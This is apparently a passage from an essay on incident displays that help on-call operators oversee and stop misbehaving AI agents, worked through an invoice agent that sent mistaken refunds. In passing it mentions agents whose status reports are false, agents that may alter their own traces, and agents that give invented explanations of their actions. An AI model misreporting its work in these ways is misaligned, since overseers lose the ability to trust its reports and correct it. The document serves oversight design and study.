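The screen contains about 150 words, labels included, and takes less than 40 seconds to read.

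Each source label also names a system. Agents may be able to alter the trace, so the screen does not label it "measured." The screen shows times because an old measurement can mislead an operator as badly as a false report. If the payment service stopped responding at 1:55, the screen should keep the last count, show its age and mark it as out of date.

The agent's status line stays on the screen even though it is wrong, because an operator might see the same words elsewhere. Showing the line near the missing approval is safer than hiding it.

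The line about customers paying twice makes this case unusually easy. For an agent whose work has no totals to compare, the "unusual events" field could show only weaker signs, such as a new tool or a sudden rise in cost.

### Evidence and the raw record

Every line on the first screen should open the evidence behind it. For the invoice agent, this evidence layer would contain:

- each refund, linked to the payments that supposedly justify it
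- the steps that might have caused the problem, in chronological order, with the exact input the model received
- each memory entry the agent retrieved, with its age and source, and a memory diff covering the past day
- the current state of spending limits, permission checks and automatic shutoffs
- the access tokens the agent has used and what else they can reach

Below that is the raw record, kept mainly for investigators. It includes the full transcript, the trace and the logs of other systems, all stored where the agent cannot write.

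*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a way to check that this record is complete. It divides the causes of agent incidents into three kinds and lists which records can reveal each. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information in a particular run. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The paper stresses that this term does not imply a humanlike mind.

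The invoice case could involve all three. The export that listed every invoice twice is a contextual factor. If the agent's software cut off the export's closing warning, that is a system factor, and only a log of that software would show it. Treating the duplicate rows as double charges is an error of understanding. An investigator who had only the chain of thought would find that error but might not notice that the warning was cut off.

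Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent uses it. A record of the payment queue would show it going from empty to 2,100 refunds when the agent made its request. As an example of a reasonable initial storage period, Ezell and colleagues give Anthropic's default of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days. That is too short for investigating memory faults, since the note that led the server agent to delete build-07 was three months old.

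The framework is a proposal for investigators, and Ezell and colleagues did not test whether it improves diagnoses. An operator does not need to classify causes during an incident, but the company can use the list beforehand to find which records it does not keep.

Any summary in the evidence layer needs its own check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests comparing summaries of traces with the raw action logs to find places where an agent's account differs from what it did. Software could do this for simple facts, such as whether the summary mentions every system the agent wrote to.

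### How many alerts a person can handle

Chemical and power plants have worked for decades on limiting the number of alarms. The main guidance is ISA-18.2, a US standard, and EEMUA 191, an industry guide whose fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended rates with actual rates in three industries:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
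|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The recommended daily average works out to one alarm every ten minutes. According to ABB, a maker of control systems, EEMUA's target after a major upset is fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. The crew at Three Mile Island received more than 100 alarms within minutes.

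The Energy Institute warns that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. It cites an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

According to Emerson, another maker of control systems, these limits come largely from the experience of companies on the committees that wrote the guidance, so they are not precise measurements of human ability. Emerson says an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, twice the recommended average. Both figures are for someone already at a console, and an engineer who has just woken up can probably handle fewer.

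Even so, the arithmetic is useful for a company with many agents. If one person watches 40 agents, 144 alerts a day is fewer than four per agent. An agent that raised an alert for every failed request would use up its share within minutes.

Grouping repeated alerts helps a great deal. At one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity. The invoice agent's 300 refunds should produce one alert with a rising count. The same limit applies to the "unusual events" field, which might show five lines and a count of the rest. Choosing those five takes judgment, and a bad choice could hide the important one, so the field should rank events by potential harm rather than recency.

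### Minute by minute

**2:00 to 2:04.** The alert reads "300 refunds in 10 minutes; a normal day has 4". The operator takes three minutes to wake up and log in, then sees on the first screen that refunds are still going out and that pausing the agent would not stop them. At 2:04 the operator holds the 1,680 refunds still waiting, after 420 have been sent.

**2:04 to 2:07.** The payment service replies "held", but that is only a reported state, so the operator watches the count for a minute. It stays at 420. The operator also pauses the agent, which might otherwise try to send the blocked refunds another way. The trace shows no new tool calls, and the mail server still shows no emails.

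**2:07 to 2:12.** Before opening the agent's explanation, the operator writes down a first guess that the customers probably paid once. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to agree with an explanation they have already seen. The operator then picks five refunds at random, opens the payments behind them, and finds that each customer paid once. If half of the refunds were justified, the chance of finding no justified refunds among five would be about 3%, so most are probably wrong. The payment service's full count is consistent with this, showing 2,100 payments for 2,100 invoices.

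**2:12 to 2:18.** The operator recalls the 230 refunds that have not yet reached a bank. The other 190, worth about $24,700, must wait for the finance team. The operator opens the earliest suspicious step, the model call at 1:45. Its input contains each invoice number twice with the same payment number, along with the memory note "duplicate invoices mean double charges". The display also shows that the software passed only 60,000 of the export's 84,000 tokens to the model.

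**2:18 to 2:24.** The reporting agent read the same export. It has only written a draft, so the operator pauses it and messages its owner. The operator also turns off the nightly job and suspends the memory note without deleting it. Otherwise, the invoice agent could start again the next night and repeat the mistake.

**2:24 to 2:30.** The operator writes a handover that lists the actions that stopped the refunds, the confirmed facts and their sources, and the open question of why the export lists each invoice twice. The operator hasn't found the original fault, but that can wait until the next day.

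This example favors the display, because every measured line is true. Suppose a fault had made the payment service record each payment twice, and the export came from those records. The first screen would show, with a "measured" label, that 2,100 customers had paid double, and the five random checks would confirm it. Only the customers' banks could reveal the mistake. But 300 refunds in ten minutes would still look strange, and holding the queue would give someone time to investigate.

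### Why not just stop everything?

Stopping the invoice agent before diagnosing the problem is clearly right, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule already treats continued uncertainty as a reason to pause. One could argue that operators should always stop the agent first, which would seem to make the display unnecessary.

A rough calculation shows when to stop first. Let p be the probability that the agent is doing harm, L the loss per minute, t the minutes needed to investigate, and C the cost of stopping an agent that was working correctly. Stopping first is better when

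p × L × t > (1 − p) × C

For the invoice agent, L is about $3,900 per minute. If the operator thinks there is a 50% chance the refunds are wrong, investigating for ten minutes before holding them has an expected cost of $19,500, while holding correct refunds for that long costs almost nothing.

Stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database to a new server might split the records between two machines and cause a $50,000 outage. If there is a 10% chance that the agent is causing harm, and the loss would be $1,000 a minute, waiting ten minutes has an expected cost of $1,000. Stopping at once has an expected cost of $45,000, so the operator should inspect the agent before deciding whether to stop it.

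Real operators will not know these numbers exactly, and the calculation leaves out harm that money cannot repair. But they need a rough idea of each number to decide, so the first screen should show the rate of refunds, the signs that something is wrong, and what happens to unfinished work.

Operators also have to know what to stop, which is harder with several agents. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that some companies will let agents respond to software failures before calling a person. Hochstein worries that people will arrive after the agents have made the system worse, and will have to work against agents that keep trying to repair it. This is a prediction, but it is a good reason to list related agents beside the stop control.

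After the stop, someone has to decide whether to restart, so stopping first mostly gives the operator more time to use the evidence layer.

### What the standards and the law require

IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems published in 2021, sets levels of transparency for different groups of people. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft, which they helped write, in *IEEE P7001*. The five groups in the draft are users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An on-call operator is partly a user and partly an investigator, so doesn't fit exactly into any of these groups.

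For robots, the draft's levels for these two groups are roughly:

| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive guide | A time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes major decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
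| 5 | Not defined | Tools for viewing the log |

This design would meet level 3 for investigators if the company used an open trace format. Level 4 is much harder to meet with a language model, because its written reasoning may leave out what influenced the model.

A language-model agent can easily produce an answer for level 3 for users, but the answer may be as unreliable as the explanations from the Replit and PocketOS agents. The draft's definition of transparency requires honest information, which Winfield and colleagues take to exclude anything false or deceptive, so an agent that invents plausible reasons might not meet that definition.

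A system could comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for a single group, and a user manual might be enough to do that. A buyer who reads that an agent "complies with IEEE 7001" should therefore ask which level it reached and for which groups.

The EU AI Act is in force, but its main requirements for logging and oversight, Articles 12 and 14, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the current dates. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Most high-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but existing systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk.

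Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and major changes, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The article doesn't require that operators be able to find information in the logs quickly. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard with more detailed rules on logging, went out for comment in May.

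The AI Act's *Article 14* is more relevant to incident displays. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Among other things, the design must help them notice anomalies, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and override or reverse that output. It must also let them interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A button that stopped the invoice agent but not its refunds would be unlikely to meet that requirement. The article sets no test for whether oversight is effective, such as how quickly people must notice a fault.

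*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures in delegation and oversight. For incident work, the simplest remedy is to save what the operator saw and did, including each alert and the first screen as it appeared then. An investigator could then tell whether the operator overlooked the queue or the display never showed it.

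### Which choices rest on evidence

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) observes that most research on the work of human oversight offers design requirements without testing them. The same is true of much of this design:

| Choice | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Measure results separately from commands | The relief-valve lamp at Three Mile Island | Evidence from an accident |
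| Show the state of limits and shutoffs | Better performance by nuclear crews | Evidence, from other automation |
| Show actions before reasoning | Navigators needed more time when the display included reasoning | Indirect evidence |
| Show contradictions without a click | Many students never opened optional information | Indirect evidence |
| Limit and group alerts | Industry guidance | Practical experience |
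| Source labels | No experiment | Judgment |
| These six fields, in three layers | Task analysis without interviews | Judgment |
| Several candidate steps in order of time | Automatic tools often name the wrong step | Judgment |

Source labels are the choice that most needs a test, because the design depends on them and people may simply ignore them.

### A test of the design

The participants should be engineers who already work on call. Each would practice for an hour and then handle eight replayed incidents of up to 30 minutes, using one of three displays:

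- **Plain logs:** the searchable logs and traces that engineers use now.
- **Layered display without source labels.**
- **Layered display with source labels.**

Comparing the two layered displays would show what the labels contribute. The plain-log group is needed to tell whether the new screens are better than what companies already have.

Six of the eight incidents would contain a planted fault, such as a doubled export, an outdated memory entry or a tool that reports success after doing nothing. The other two would look alarming but be harmless, so an engineer who always stopped the agent would not get a perfect score. In four incidents, the agent's account would also contain a false claim, and the plain-log group would see the same claim in the agent's messages. In one of these four, a "measured" field should be wrong too, to test whether the label makes people trust the field too much.

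In two of the incidents, the experimenters would run a freeze probe, blanking the screen and asking the engineer questions based on the task analysis. They would then turn the screen back on and time how long the engineer took to find the answers. The incident clock would stop during these questions.

The main results to record are:

- **Time:** minutes until the harm stops, and minutes until a correct diagnosis.
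- **Correct diagnosis:** a score from someone who doesn't know which display the engineer used.
- **False claims accepted and true claims rejected:** two separate counts, because agreement bias can hide behind a good average.
- **Unnecessary stops:** how often engineers stop a harmless run when stopping is costly.
- **Unjustified certainty:** how sure engineers are of diagnoses that turn out to be wrong.

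To measure certainty, each engineer would give a probability that their diagnosis is correct. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the result, counting a correct diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes score worst. An engineer with a wrong diagnosis scores 0.81 if they were 90% sure and 0.36 if they were 60% sure.

The test would need a lot of people. Students in the vehicle experiment accepted 27% of wrong recommendations even with the more transparent display. Suppose labels could reduce that to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each display needs about

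7.84 × (0.27 × 0.73 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.27 − 0.15)² ≈ 177 judgments

If each engineer judges four false claims, the study needs 45 engineers for each display, or 135 in total. The real number would be higher, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. A company could reduce the number by starting with the two layered displays and putting more false claims in each incident, but a study with a dozen volunteers would not settle the question.

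People in a test also expect something to be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring everyday attention by planting known errors in an agent's ordinary output and recording whether its overseers notice them. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. A company that tries it should tell its staff, keep the results out of performance reviews, and plant the errors only where a wrong response cannot affect a customer.

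Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools are necessary but not enough, because tired people approve things without reading them and people who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill to judge it. The test should therefore include some sessions at the end of a long shift, since a display that works only for a rested engineer would not have helped at 2:00.
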